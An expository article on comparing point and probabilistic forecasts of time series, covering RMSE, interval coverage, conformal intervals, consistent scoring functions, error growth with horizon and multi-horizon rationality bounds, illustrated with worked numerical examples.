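# Comparing point and probabilistic forecasts of multivariate time series: RMSE, interval coverage and the trade-offs between them

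## Forecasts, horizons and intervals: the background

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a household's electricity use on each day for five years. A multivariate time series follows several quantities over the same dates, such as the electricity use of 38 households in one city or the temperature, wind and pressure at one weather station. Forecasting means using the measurements up to some date to predict later ones. People who compare forecasting models often summarize the results with two numbers. The root-mean-squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the gap between forecasts and outcomes. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the ranges issued with the forecasts.

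### Origins, horizons and the table of errors

Every forecast has two time labels. The forecast origin is the last time point whose data the forecast may use. The horizon is the number of steps between the origin and the time that the forecast is about. With daily data, a forecast from Sunday for Wednesday has horizon 3. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, calls it essential to give both labels, and writes every forecast error with both attached:

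error(origin, horizon) = outcome at (origin + horizon) − forecast made at the origin for that horizon

Terms for the forecast horizon vary between authors. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, use "forecast horizon" for the whole future period that a model must forecast. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, calls the number of steps ahead of a single forecast its "lead time" and writes "h7" for days 1 to 7 pooled together. A results column headed "7" may therefore hold the error for the seventh day alone or an average over the week.

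Testing a model from a single origin takes little computation but is unreliable, because an outlier or a level shift (a sudden lasting change in the mean) just after that origin can make a poor model look best. Documentation on the R Project site gives this as the reason for rolling-origin evaluation, in which the tester makes forecasts from one origin, moves the origin forward, gives the model the new data, and repeats this until the data run out. The documentation's example has 25 observations. With origins at times 15 to 22 and forecasts up to three steps ahead, every forecast can be compared with an outcome, so the test yields eight errors at each horizon. Using origins 17 to 24 instead leaves more data for the first fit, but some forecasts from the last origins extend past the end of the series. This leaves eight errors at horizon 1, seven at horizon 2 and six at horizon 3, so the errors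 at different horizons no longer come from the same set of origins.

The choice of validation method can change which model ranks best, as *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) shows for air pollution. On one fixed split of the data, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, looked uniformly better than repeating the last value. Over monthly rolling origins, it lost that consistent advantage at short horizons, and SARIMA, a classical seasonal model, outperformed it at every horizon from 1 to 7.

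As the forecast origin moves, the tester can refit the model on all the data so far, refit it on a recent window of fixed length, or keep its parameters and only feed in the new observations. Neupane refits the classical statistical models at every fourth origin, trains the neural networks once before the test period, and does not fit the pretrained models at all. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that rolling tests can easily leak, meaning that a model trains on outcomes it is tested on, because the outcomes of one round become training data for the next.

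Neupane's study covers 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Each model forecasts from 48 weekly origins at horizons of 1 to 30 days, which gives 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts. The errors form a three-dimensional table indexed by origin, horizon and variable (here, the home). Each cell can also hold the limits of an interval around the forecast. Measures of forecast quality differ in how they score each cell and in which cells they average together.

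The count of 54,720 overstates the amount of evidence. The test period has 359 days, so the 38 homes have only 13,642 distinct outcomes, and each appears in the table about four times at different horizons. All 48 forecast origins fall on a Sunday, so every one-day-ahead forecast is for a Monday.

### Point forecasts, distributions and intervals

A point forecast is a single number for a future value. A predictive distribution gives the probabilities that a model assigns to all possible future values. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats point forecasts, quantiles and intervals as summaries of that distribution. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. Some models, including Neupane's, use the median as their point forecast. Others use the mean, which is the best choice when forecasts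 are scored by RMSE.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, called its nominal level. A central interval leaves out equal probability on either side, so a central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile (Gneiting, slides on scoring forecasts). Chatfield distinguishes prediction intervals from confidence intervals, which many textbooks confuse with them. A confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a population average, whereas a prediction interval is for a value that is still random when the forecast is made. A prediction interval must therefore allow for noise even when the forecaster knows the average exactly.

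With these definitions the two headline measures take one line each. Pick any N cells of the table, each with an outcome y, a point forecast ŷ, and interval limits L and U:

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (y − ŷ)² )

coverage = (1/N) Σ 1{L ≤ y ≤ U}

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise.

### Stationary series and random walks

The width an interval needs to achieve its stated coverage at a long horizon depends on the kind of series. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that in a strictly stationary series, the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values is the same wherever in time the run starts. This condition is hard to check and stronger than most work needs. Imperial College London's teaching page *Strict Stationarity* gives a weaker version for everyday use, which requires a constant mean, a constant variance, and an autocovariance (the covariance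 between the series and its own earlier values) that does not depend on time. "Stationary" without qualification usually means this weaker condition. Trends, seasonal swings, changes in volatility and level shifts all violate it.

The simplest non-stationary process is the random walk, whose next value is the current value plus unpredictable noise:

y(t+1) = y(t) + noise

A random walk has no level to return to, so the best point forecast at any horizon is the last observed value. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a more elaborate method can beat this "naive" forecast on a true random walk only by chance. The forecast error at horizon h is the sum of h separate noise terms, so its variance is h times the variance of one term and its standard deviation grows with √h. With noise of standard deviation 1, the error 24 steps ahead has a standard deviation of about 4.9. In a stationary series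 the growth levels off, because the error from a sensible forecast never needs to exceed the series' long-run spread.

### Where the intervals come from

The oldest way to construct a prediction interval uses the error variance. A statistical model implies a variance for its error at each horizon, and the interval is the point forecast plus or minus a multiple of the corresponding standard deviation. For a 90% interval with normal errors, the multiple is 1.645. Chatfield recommends checking that the errors are roughly normal. He also objects to multiplying the one-step error variance by h to get the variance at horizon h, as some writers do when they lack a proper formula. This is right for a random walk but can be badly wrong for other models.

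Many newer models produce the distribution themselves. They include time series foundation models, large networks that developers train once on many series and then apply to new ones without retraining. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) separates those that generate random future paths (Chronos-T5, Moirai and Sundial) from those that output nine quantiles directly, at levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 (Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt, TiRex and TimesFM). For the first group, the study draws 100 paths per forecast and computes the quantiles from them. *Toto 2.0* (2026), which describes another model with a nine-quantile output, calls this design standard among the leading models.

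Developers train such outputs with the pinball loss, which weights overprediction and underprediction differently. At level 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the predicted quantile and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. The average loss is therefore lowest when the prediction is the value that outcomes exceed one time in ten. The widest central interval in the nine-level format runs from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile and has a nominal level of 80%. A central 90% interval needs the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, which have to be extrapolated.

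The remaining method builds intervals from a model's past forecast errors rather than from uncertainty estimates derived from the model. Chatfield credits an early version to Williams and Goodman, who in 1971 fitted a model to the first part of a series on business telephone lines, recorded its errors on the second part, and built intervals from those. The errors must come from data not used to fit the model. In one case Chatfield reports, neural networks fitted to a well-known airline series had one-step errors about twice as spread out on new data as on the training data.

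Conformal prediction turns this idea into a procedure with a guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" form. The forecaster fits the model on one part of the data, then records the absolute error of each forecast on a separate calibration part and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With n errors and a 90% target, the error at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, becomes the half-width of the interval around each new point forecast. With 99 calibration errors, that is the 90th smallest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the intuition that an interval of this width would have contained about 90% of the calibration outcomes.

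*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the natural extension to several horizons, with a separate set of errors and a separate width for each. This uses up data quickly. Neupane, for example, builds intervals for the decision-tree models from the last eight 30-day windows of training data, separately for each home and horizon, which leaves eight errors per width. By the rank rule above, eight errors are enough for an 80% interval, whose half-width is the largest of the eight, but too few for a 90% interval of finite width.

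The guarantee is that a new interval contains its outcome with at least the target probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. But it requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. The order of a time series carries information, so this assumption almost always fails to some degree. Stocker and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is small for a stationary series whose dependence on the past fades quickly. A change in the distribution is much worse. They imagine a website whose traffic triples permanently after a viral video on 1 December, so that calibration errors from January to November are no guide to the December errors.

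### One series and three forecasters

A small artificial series makes it possible to work out exactly what each measure reports, because the truth is known. Its rule is

y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + noise

where the noise is normal, independent from step to step, and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each value keeps nine tenths of the previous one and adds a fresh shock. Chatfield gives the general form, the first-order autoregressive model, and its condition for stationarity: the coefficient must lie between −1 and 1. At exactly 1 the series would be a random walk. At 0.9 it wanders, sometimes for a long while, and drifts back towards 0. Its long-run variance v must reproduce itself from one step to the next, so v = 0.81v + 1, which gives v = 5.263 and a long-run standard deviation of 2.294.

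Three forecasters issue a point forecast and a 90% interval for this series at every horizon h.

The informed forecaster uses the true model. Its point forecast h steps ahead is the current value times 0.9^h. Its error variance is 1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81^(h−1), which equals (1 − 0.81^h)/0.19. The half-width of its interval is 1.645 times the square root of that variance.

The long-run-mean forecaster ignores the current value. It always forecasts 0, with a half-width of 1.645 × 2.294 = 3.774.

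The fixed-width forecaster issues the informed point forecast but keeps the one-step half-width, 1.645, at every horizon. People do this in practice. Besher and colleagues describe the pre-control limits method, which assumes constant error variance and puts a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of past errors around each point forecast.

Suppose the series stands at 3 at the forecast origin. The forecasters then issue these intervals:

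| Horizon | Informed point forecast | Informed interval | Long-run-mean interval | Fixed-width interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 | −3.8 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| 6 | 1.6 | −1.6 to 4.8 | −3.8 to 3.8 | −0.1 to 3.2 |
| 24 | 0.2 | −3.5 to 4.0 | −3.8 to 3.8 | −1.4 to 1.9 |

One step ahead, the informed and fixed-width forecasters make the same forecast. By 24 steps, the current value has almost no effect on the informed forecast, and the informed interval is nearly the same as the one the long-run-mean forecaster uses at every horizon.

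## What RMSE measures at a single horizon

For one variable at one horizon, say six steps ahead, the RMSE over all forecast origins depends on both how noisy the series is and how far the forecasts are from the best ones available. Squaring the errors makes it possible to separate these two effects exactly.

### Noise plus distance from the mean

At the forecast origin the outcome Y is still random. Write μ for its mean given everything the forecaster knows at that point (the conditional mean), and x for any point forecast. Adding and subtracting μ inside the error gives

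(Y − x)² = (Y − μ)² + 2(Y − μ)(μ − x) + (μ − x)²

Now average over the possible values of Y. The first term becomes the variance of Y. In the middle term, μ − x is a fixed number and Y − μ averages to zero, so the term vanishes. That leaves

expected squared error = variance of Y given the origin + (x − μ)²

The expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome plus (x − μ)², where μ is the outcome's mean given what the forecaster knows. A University of Bristol teaching note calls this Steiner's theorem, which physicists know from moments of inertia. The variance does not depend on x, so no choice of forecast can reduce it, but more information can. For example, a wind forecast may explain part of what looks like noise to a model that has only past electricity prices. The second term is zero only when x = μ, so the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error.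 Hodson (2022) points out in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that taking the square root does not change the ranking of models. It also puts the result back into the units of the data.

In the artificial series from the previous section, the variance six steps ahead is 3.777. The informed and fixed-width forecasters both issue the conditional mean, so their RMSE is √3.777 = 1.943. The long-run-mean forecaster always issues 0. The squared distance between 0 and the conditional mean averages 0.81⁶ × 5.263 = 1.486 over all origins, so its RMSE is √(3.777 + 1.486) = 2.294.

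The noise makes this gap look small. The long-run-mean forecasts typically lie √1.486 = 1.22 away from the best possible forecast, yet their RMSE is only 0.35 higher. Mean squared errors are easier to compare because subtracting one from the other cancels the noise variance, leaving 5.263 − 3.777 = 1.486. On real data nobody knows the noise variance, so a single RMSE cannot show whether the model is poor or the series is hard to forecast. The difference between two models' mean squared errors on the same outcomes shows, up to sampling error, which model is closer to the conditional mean.

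### Means, medians and consistent scoring functions

The best forecast under absolute error is the median rather than the mean. Raising x by a small step increases the absolute error by that step for every outcome below x and reduces it by the same step for every outcome above, so raising x lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above x. (Absolute error is twice the pinball loss at level 0.5.) For a symmetric distribution, such as the normal one in the artificial series, the mean and the median are equal. For skewed quantities such as rainfall, prices or sales, they can differ widely.

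Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general theory. He uses "functional" for a rule that turns a distribution into a number, such as its mean or its 0.9 quantile, and "scoring function" for an error measure S(x, y) that compares a forecast x with an outcome y. A scoring function is consistent for a functional if, whatever the distribution of Y, no forecast x has a lower expected score than the functional's value t:

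E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every x

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a functional if the functional's value is the only forecast that minimizes the expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when the variance is finite, and absolute error is strictly consistent for the median when the mean is finite.

Squared error is only one of infinitely many scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, each of them can be built from some convex function φ and its slope φ′ by the rule

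S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Up to a constant factor, it is the only member of the family that depends on the difference y − x alone, so an error of 2 counts the same whether the outcome is 10 or 1,000. According to *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018), two methods can swap ranks depending on which member of the family the tester uses. Agreeing to forecast the mean therefore does not fully determine how to rank the forecasts.

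Whether a model forecasts the mean or the median often depends on its training loss. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that a foundation model trained on squared error outputs means, while one trained on absolute error outputs medians. RMSE therefore favours the first model and mean absolute error (MAE) the second, even if their forecasts are equally informative.

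Scoring mean forecasts by absolute error can change the ranking of good forecasters. In a synthetic experiment on waiting times, *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) reports mean squared errors of 0.987 and 1.229 for the two best of five forecasters when each issues its mean. The same forecasts have absolute errors of 0.729 and 0.706, which reverses the order. When both forecasters issue their medians instead, their absolute errors are 0.686 and 0.754, which restores the original order.

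### Gneiting's volatile asset

Gneiting's own demonstration is more drastic. He simulated a daily asset value that is the square of a normal variable with mean 0 and a changing variance:

today's variance = 0.20 × yesterday's value + 0.75 × yesterday's variance + 0.05

A large value makes the next day's variance larger, so calm and volatile periods alternate. The conditional mean of the asset value is today's variance. The distribution is heavily skewed, and its median is 0.455 times its mean.

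Three forecasters issue one-day-ahead forecasts. The statistician knows the process and today's variance, and issues the conditional mean. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05, whatever has happened. Gneiting later adds a fourth, Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge but learns the error measure in advance and issues the best forecast for it. These are the average scores over 100,000 days:

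| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the statistician, the optimist and the pessimist, the statistician does best only on squared error. The pessimist narrowly beats her on absolute error because the statistician forecasts the conditional mean, and the outcome falls below it on about 68% of days. Absolute percentage error divides by the outcome, which is often almost zero, so the smallest forecast does best. Relative error divides by the forecast, so the optimist's constant 5 keeps the ratio low. Mr. Bayes wins or ties on every measure by forecasting today's variance for squared error, 0.455 times that variance for absolute error,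 2.366 times it for relative error, and a number just above zero for percentage error.

The squared-error column also matches the split into noise and distance. For a constant forecast, the mean squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between the forecast and their average. The outcomes average about 1 here, so the distance contributes 4² = 16 for the optimist and 0.95² = 0.90 for the pessimist. Subtracting these from the mean squared errors of 22.73 and 7.61 leaves 6.7 in both cases, which is the variance of the simulated outcomes.

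Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" point forecast and then applying "some" error measure is "not a meaningful endeavor". He recommends that the tester either announce the measure in advance, or ask for a named functional and use a measure consistent with it. Common practice was far from this. In the business surveys from 1995 to 2007 that he cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error, the measure on which the pessimist beat the statistician by a factor of 18.

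### Demand that is mostly zero

The same problem affects current foundation models on intermittent demand, such as sales of a spare part that customers buy occasionally. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compares Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, with classical methods on series simulated from nine known processes. In the intermittent process, a demand occurs in each period with probability 0.3, and its size is 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 4. About 70% of the values are therefore zero.

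Since the process is known, we can calculate the scores of simple forecasts directly. The mean demand is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and the median is 0. Always forecasting 0 gives an MAE of 1.50 and an RMSE of 2.95. Always forecasting 1.5 gives an MAE of 2.11 and an RMSE of 2.54. Forecasting the median therefore gives an MAE about 29% lower, while forecasting the mean gives an RMSE about 14% lower.

TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles and uses the median as its point forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues scored it with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE by the average error of a naive forecast on the series' own history, and with RMSSE, the equivalent for squared errors. Neither division changes which forecast is best, because the denominator is fixed before the forecast starts. TimesFM-3's MASE was 21.7% to 26.5% below that of the best general-purpose method, but its RMSSE was worse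 at all four series lengths. The study then added simpler forecasts and a second version of TimesFM-3 that issues the average of its nine quantiles, a rough estimate of the mean:

| Point forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Scaled bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
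| Mean of the history | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| AutoARIMA (classical) | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 | −0.05 to −0.03 |

The all-zero forecast has the lowest MASE at every length, although it is useless for ordering stock. TimesFM-3's advantage on MASE comes from forecasting close to zero, and the four other foundation models in the study behave in much the same way. Averaging TimesFM-3's quantiles leaves the model and its predictive distribution unchanged, but it removes most of the bias and brings RMSSE level with the classical methods. It also makes MASE much higher.

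Switching from the median to the average had less effect on the other eight processes. It changed the error by no more than 0.01 on seven of them and raised it from 0.835 to 0.875 on the eighth, which has a level shift.

### A few large errors

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Suppose model A makes nine errors of size 1 and one of size 10, while model B makes ten errors of size 2.5. Model A has the lower MAE, 1.9 against 2.5, but the higher RMSE, 3.30 against 2.50. Its single large error accounts for 92% of its total squared error and 53% of its total absolute error. The better choice depends on whether an error of 10 does more harm than ten errors of 1, which may be the case for a power grid but may not be for a warehouse.

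Hodson defends each measure with a likelihood argument. If errors are independent and normal, the model with the lowest RMSE is the one most likely to have generated the data. If they instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, it is the model with the lowest MAE. Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error is optimal for normal errors, but he let Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often works better in practice because real observations include outliers. The likelihood argument concerns how efficiently a measure uses the data. Gneiting's objection still stands, because both of Hodson's distributions are symmetric, so their mean and median are equal.

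Gneiting's asset shows how strongly rare events can affect a mean squared error. Given today's variance σ², the statistician's expected squared error is 2σ⁴. The long-run average of σ⁴ must stay the same from one day to the next, as the variance did in the artificial series, so the rule above gives average = 0.0975 + 0.9825 × average. The average is therefore 5.57, and the statistician's long-run mean squared error is 11.1. The simulation produced 5.07, less than half of that, from 100,000 forecasts. Most of the missing error comes from bursts of volatility so rare that even a run this long can contain too few of them. The same calculation for absolute error gives 0.97, which matches the simulation.

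### Averaging before or after the root

Studies often compute one RMSE per block of data, such as a month or a forecast date, and then average the RMSEs. This gives a different number from pooling all the squared errors and taking one root at the end. Suppose a test covers a calm month and a stormy month with equally many forecasts:

| | Calm month RMSE | Stormy month RMSE | Average of the two | Root of pooled squared errors |
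|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 7 | 4 | √((1 + 49)/2) = 5 |
| Model B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Model A has the lower average RMSE, and model B has the lower pooled RMSE. The pooled mean square equals the square of the average RMSE plus the variance of the RMSEs across blocks, which for model A is 16 + 9 = 25. The pooled RMSE is therefore never smaller than the average RMSE, and the gap grows as the RMSEs vary more across blocks. If each block holds a single forecast, its RMSE is the absolute error, so the average RMSE is the MAE, for which the best forecast is the median. Averaging over small blocks moves the measure part of the way toward the MAE.

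Weather forecasters have used both versions. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, averages over time inside the root, in line with the World Meteorological Organization. Its first edition averaged outside the root. The developers found that the two versions differ by less than 2% on average, probably because each block is a map of the whole globe and the RMSE varies little between maps. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) still averages the RMSEs of separate forecasts, so figures from different weather papers are not always comparable.

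The differences can be larger for business data. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) tested 24 methods on monthly sales to 1,887 customers of an online marketplace. LightGBM and a seasonal trend model had a lower average RMSSE than the company's existing method, but their errors were significantly higher when pooled across all customers and months. The pooled test used absolute errors instead of squared ones, which may partly explain the reversal.

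### What RMSE leaves out

RMSE depends on outcomes and point forecasts, not on interval limits. Six steps ahead, the informed and fixed-width forecasters have the same RMSE, 1.943, because they issue the same point forecasts. The informed interval extends 3.20 to either side of the forecast, and the fixed-width interval extends only 1.645. Both forecasters state 90% coverage, but only the informed forecaster's intervals achieve it.

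In the artificial series, multiplying the RMSE by 1.645 gives the correct interval half-width, 1.645 × 1.943 = 3.20, because the errors are normal and equally variable at every origin. In Gneiting's simulation, the spread of the errors changes from day to day. The statistician's RMSE is 2.25 overall, but the standard deviation of her error is √2 times the day's variance, so it is 0.7 on a day with variance 0.5 and 5.7 on a day with variance 4. A single width based on the RMSE would be too wide on calm days and too narrow on volatile ones.

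Even for models that generate many possible futures, RMSE usually doesn't measure how much those futures differ, because testers compute it from their average. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) points out that a set of identical, blurry forecasts could have a good RMSE while missing extreme events and providing no information about probabilities.

*Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) tests two electricity price models that resemble the informed and fixed-width forecasters. They share an underlying point forecast and differ only in how they model the errors around it. Their RMSE and MAE are close at every lead time, but the quality of their predictive distributions differs.

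## RMSE at short and long horizons

The error of a forecast h steps ahead contains every shock that arrives between the forecast origin and the target date. In the artificial series, y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + noise. Applying this rule h times in a row gives

y(t+h) = 0.9^h y(t) + noise(t+h) + 0.9 noise(t+h−1) + … + 0.9^(h−1) noise(t+1)

The first term is the informed forecaster's point forecast, and the remaining terms are its error. The shocks are independent with variance 1, so the variances of the error terms add up to a total error variance of (1 − 0.81^h)/0.19.

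Shocks that occur long before the target date add little to the forecast error variance, because most of their effect has faded by then. The variance therefore levels off at 1/0.19 = 5.263, the long-run variance of the series. The informed forecaster's RMSE is 1.00 at horizon 1, 1.94 at horizon 6 and 2.29 at horizon 24, while the long-run-mean forecaster's RMSE is 2.29 throughout. The two differ by a factor of 2.3 at one step ahead but by only 0.3% at 24 steps, so a tester who looked only at the longer horizon would judge them equally good.

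### How fast the error grows

In a random walk, where shocks never fade, the RMSE grows as √h and is 1, 2.45 and 4.90 at the same three horizons. *Multi-Step Estimation for Forecasting* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) states more generally that the squared error stays bounded for a stationary series and grows in proportion to h for a nonstationary series whose step-to-step changes are stationary.

The error from a misestimated trend grows faster with the horizon than the error from random noise. Suppose a random walk also rises by a fixed amount per step, and a forecaster estimates that amount by averaging the last 50 changes. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the estimate is typically off by 1/√50 = 0.14. This error adds up over the steps, contributing 0.14 at horizon 1, 0.85 at horizon 6 and 3.39 at horizon 24. The total error variance at horizon h is h + h²/50.

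| Horizon | Artificial series, informed forecast | Random walk, last value | Random walk with estimated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.59 |
| 24 | 2.29 | 4.90 | 5.96 |
| 100 | 2.29 | 10.00 | 17.32 |

The slope error accounts for 2% of the squared error one step ahead, about a third at 24 steps and two thirds at 100. Short-horizon RMSE is therefore a poor test of whether a model has the trend right.

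The shape of the RMSE curve can help distinguish a stationary series from a random walk, but only if the test includes long enough horizons. With a coefficient of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the artificial series would still be stationary, with a long-run standard deviation of 7.09. Its RMSE at 24 steps would be 4.39, still rising and close to the random walk's 4.90.

### Predictability as a ratio

RMSE is in the units of the data, so it cannot show which of two series is easier to forecast. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, compare a series with itself instead. Their measure sets the expected loss of the best forecast at a short horizon j against that of the best forecast at a long horizon k:

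P(j, k) = 1 − (expected loss at horizon j) / (expected loss at horizon k)

The loss can be squared error or another function of the error. P is 0 when the short-horizon forecast is no more accurate than the long-horizon one, and it approaches 1 as the short-horizon error becomes small relative to the long-horizon error. For a stationary series under squared error, k can be infinite, in which case the denominator is the long-run variance and P is similar to the R² of a regression. In the artificial series, P then equals 0.81^h, which is 81% at one step, 28% at six, 8% at twelve and 0.6% at 24.

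A random walk has no long-run variance, so the long horizon k must be finite, and P = 1 − j/k for a forecast j steps ahead. P depends heavily on k. For a six-step forecast, it is 75% when k = 24 and 94% when k = 100. A predictability figure for a non-stationary series therefore means little unless k is reported with it.

Diebold and Kilian apply the measure to quarterly US investment, with k set at 40 quarters. The predictability of private investment is close to 80% one quarter ahead, about 20% one year ahead and essentially zero beyond two years. Changes in business inventories are almost unpredictable beyond a year, but the predictability of investment in structures stays above 20% even after five years. Diebold and Kilian estimated these figures from autoregressions (regressions of a series on its own past values) rather than from a record of forecasts and outcomes, so they depend on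 the fitted models being roughly right. Many of the 90% confidence intervals around the figures are wide.

### The last informative horizon

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, work from recorded forecasts and call a forecast uninformative at a given horizon if its expected squared error is at least as large as the variance of the target around its own mean. One of their tests compares the mean squared error with the variance of the outcomes in the test period. The other regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks whether the slope is reliably positive. The tester begins at the shortest horizon and moves outward until the test fails to reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are uninformative. The maximum informative horizon is the last one before that failure.

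The procedure needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it works for surveys. Breitung and Knüppel apply it to the average forecasts from Consensus Economics' polls of professional forecasters, for the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead. For gross domestic product (GDP) growth, the median maximum horizon is 1.5 quarters on the first test and 2 on the second. For consumer price inflation, it is 3 quarters on both tests.

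That does not make inflation easier to forecast, because the survey asks for GDP growth over the previous quarter but inflation over the previous year. The Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018) explains that a yearly rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, some of which forecasters already know when they make a short-horizon forecast. It reports that forecasts of yearly inflation are informative for three quarters, but forecasts of quarterly inflation only for the current quarter. Forecast errors for totals or yearly changes are therefore not comparable with errors for single periods, even at the same horizon.

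The maximum horizon also depends on what forecasters know. Breitung and Knüppel leave out periods with large changes in value-added tax, which governments announce well in advance. When they include those periods for Japan, inflation forecasts become informative at least six quarters ahead.

Sample size also limits what these tests can detect. In the artificial series, 0.81^h never reaches zero, so the informed forecast is always slightly informative, and a test can only find the horizon where the remaining signal is too weak to detect with the available data. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a weakly predictable series of the same type, with forecasts that were informative four or more steps ahead. Using 50 or 100 forecasts, their tests detected this in only 1% to 3% of runs, and the most common estimate of the maximum horizon was one step. An estimated maximum horizon is therefore better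 read as a cautious figure than as the point where forecasts stop being informative.

### The Patton-Timmermann bounds

For good forecasts, error should not fall as the horizon grows. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, turn this into a check on whether forecasts are optimal. Take two forecasts of Friday's value, one made on Monday and one on Thursday. On Thursday the forecaster could simply reissue Monday's number. An optimal forecast has the lowest expected squared error of all the numbers available at the time, so Thursday's optimal forecast cannot be worse on average than Monday's:

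expected squared error at the short horizon ≤ expected squared error at the long horizon

This inequality holds for any single target date, whether or not the series is stationary. If the series is stationary, the expected squared error at a given horizon is the same for every date, so the inequality also holds between errors for different dates. Most studies compare errors for different dates when they compute an RMSE curve.

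A second bound is that the variance of optimal forecasts must fall as the horizon grows. An optimal forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, so the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the mean squared error, which grows with the horizon. In the artificial series, this sum is 4.263 + 1 = 5.263 at one step and 1.486 + 3.777 = 5.263 at six. A tester can check the bound from the forecasts alone, before any outcome is available.

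Patton and Timmermann applied both bounds to the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts for 1981 to 2000. For the GDP deflator, a broad price index, the squared errors gave no evidence against optimality. But the forecasts varied more at long horizons than at short ones, which cannot happen if they are optimal and the series is stationary.

When the RMSE curve does fall, the forecasts may be at fault. Patton and Timmermann construct an example from the series

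y(t) = 0.1 y(t−1) + 0.8 y(t−2) + noise

Suppose neighbouring values of a series have a correlation of 0.5, and values two steps apart have a correlation of 0.85. If a forecaster uses only the latest value and fits a separate regression for each horizon, the mean squared error is 75% of the variance one step ahead and 28% two steps ahead. Reusing the two-step forecast made one step earlier would reduce the one-step error to 28%. A model that uses the latest two values would reach 27% at both horizons.

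RMSE may also be lower at a longer horizon because the series changed. Patton and Timmermann point to the Great Moderation, the drop in the volatility of the US economy around 1984. A one-year forecast made in 1982 was for 1983, when growth was still volatile, while a three-year forecast made in the same year was for 1985, when it was calmer. Even optimal forecasts could have had larger errors at the shorter horizon. Holding the target dates fixed and varying only the horizon avoids this problem, because the expected squared error of an optimal forecast then cannot fall as the horizon grows, even if the series is not stationary.

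Samples that cover different quarters at different horizons cause the same problem. The full Greenbook record of 89 quarters has more short-horizon forecasts from the early 1980s, when inflation was volatile, and more long-horizon forecasts from the calm end of the period. On this record, the inflation forecasts violate the squared-error bound, with a p-value (the probability of a violation at least this large if the bound held) below 0.001. When Patton and Timmermann keep only the 79 quarters with forecasts at all six horizons, the p-value is 0.64.

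Calendar effects are easier to miss. All of Neupane's forecasts of household electricity use start on a Sunday, so horizons 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29 always fall on a Monday. If Mondays are hard to forecast, the error can drop from horizon 1 to horizon 2 even for perfect models. The bound still applies between horizons 1 and 8, since both fall on a Monday.

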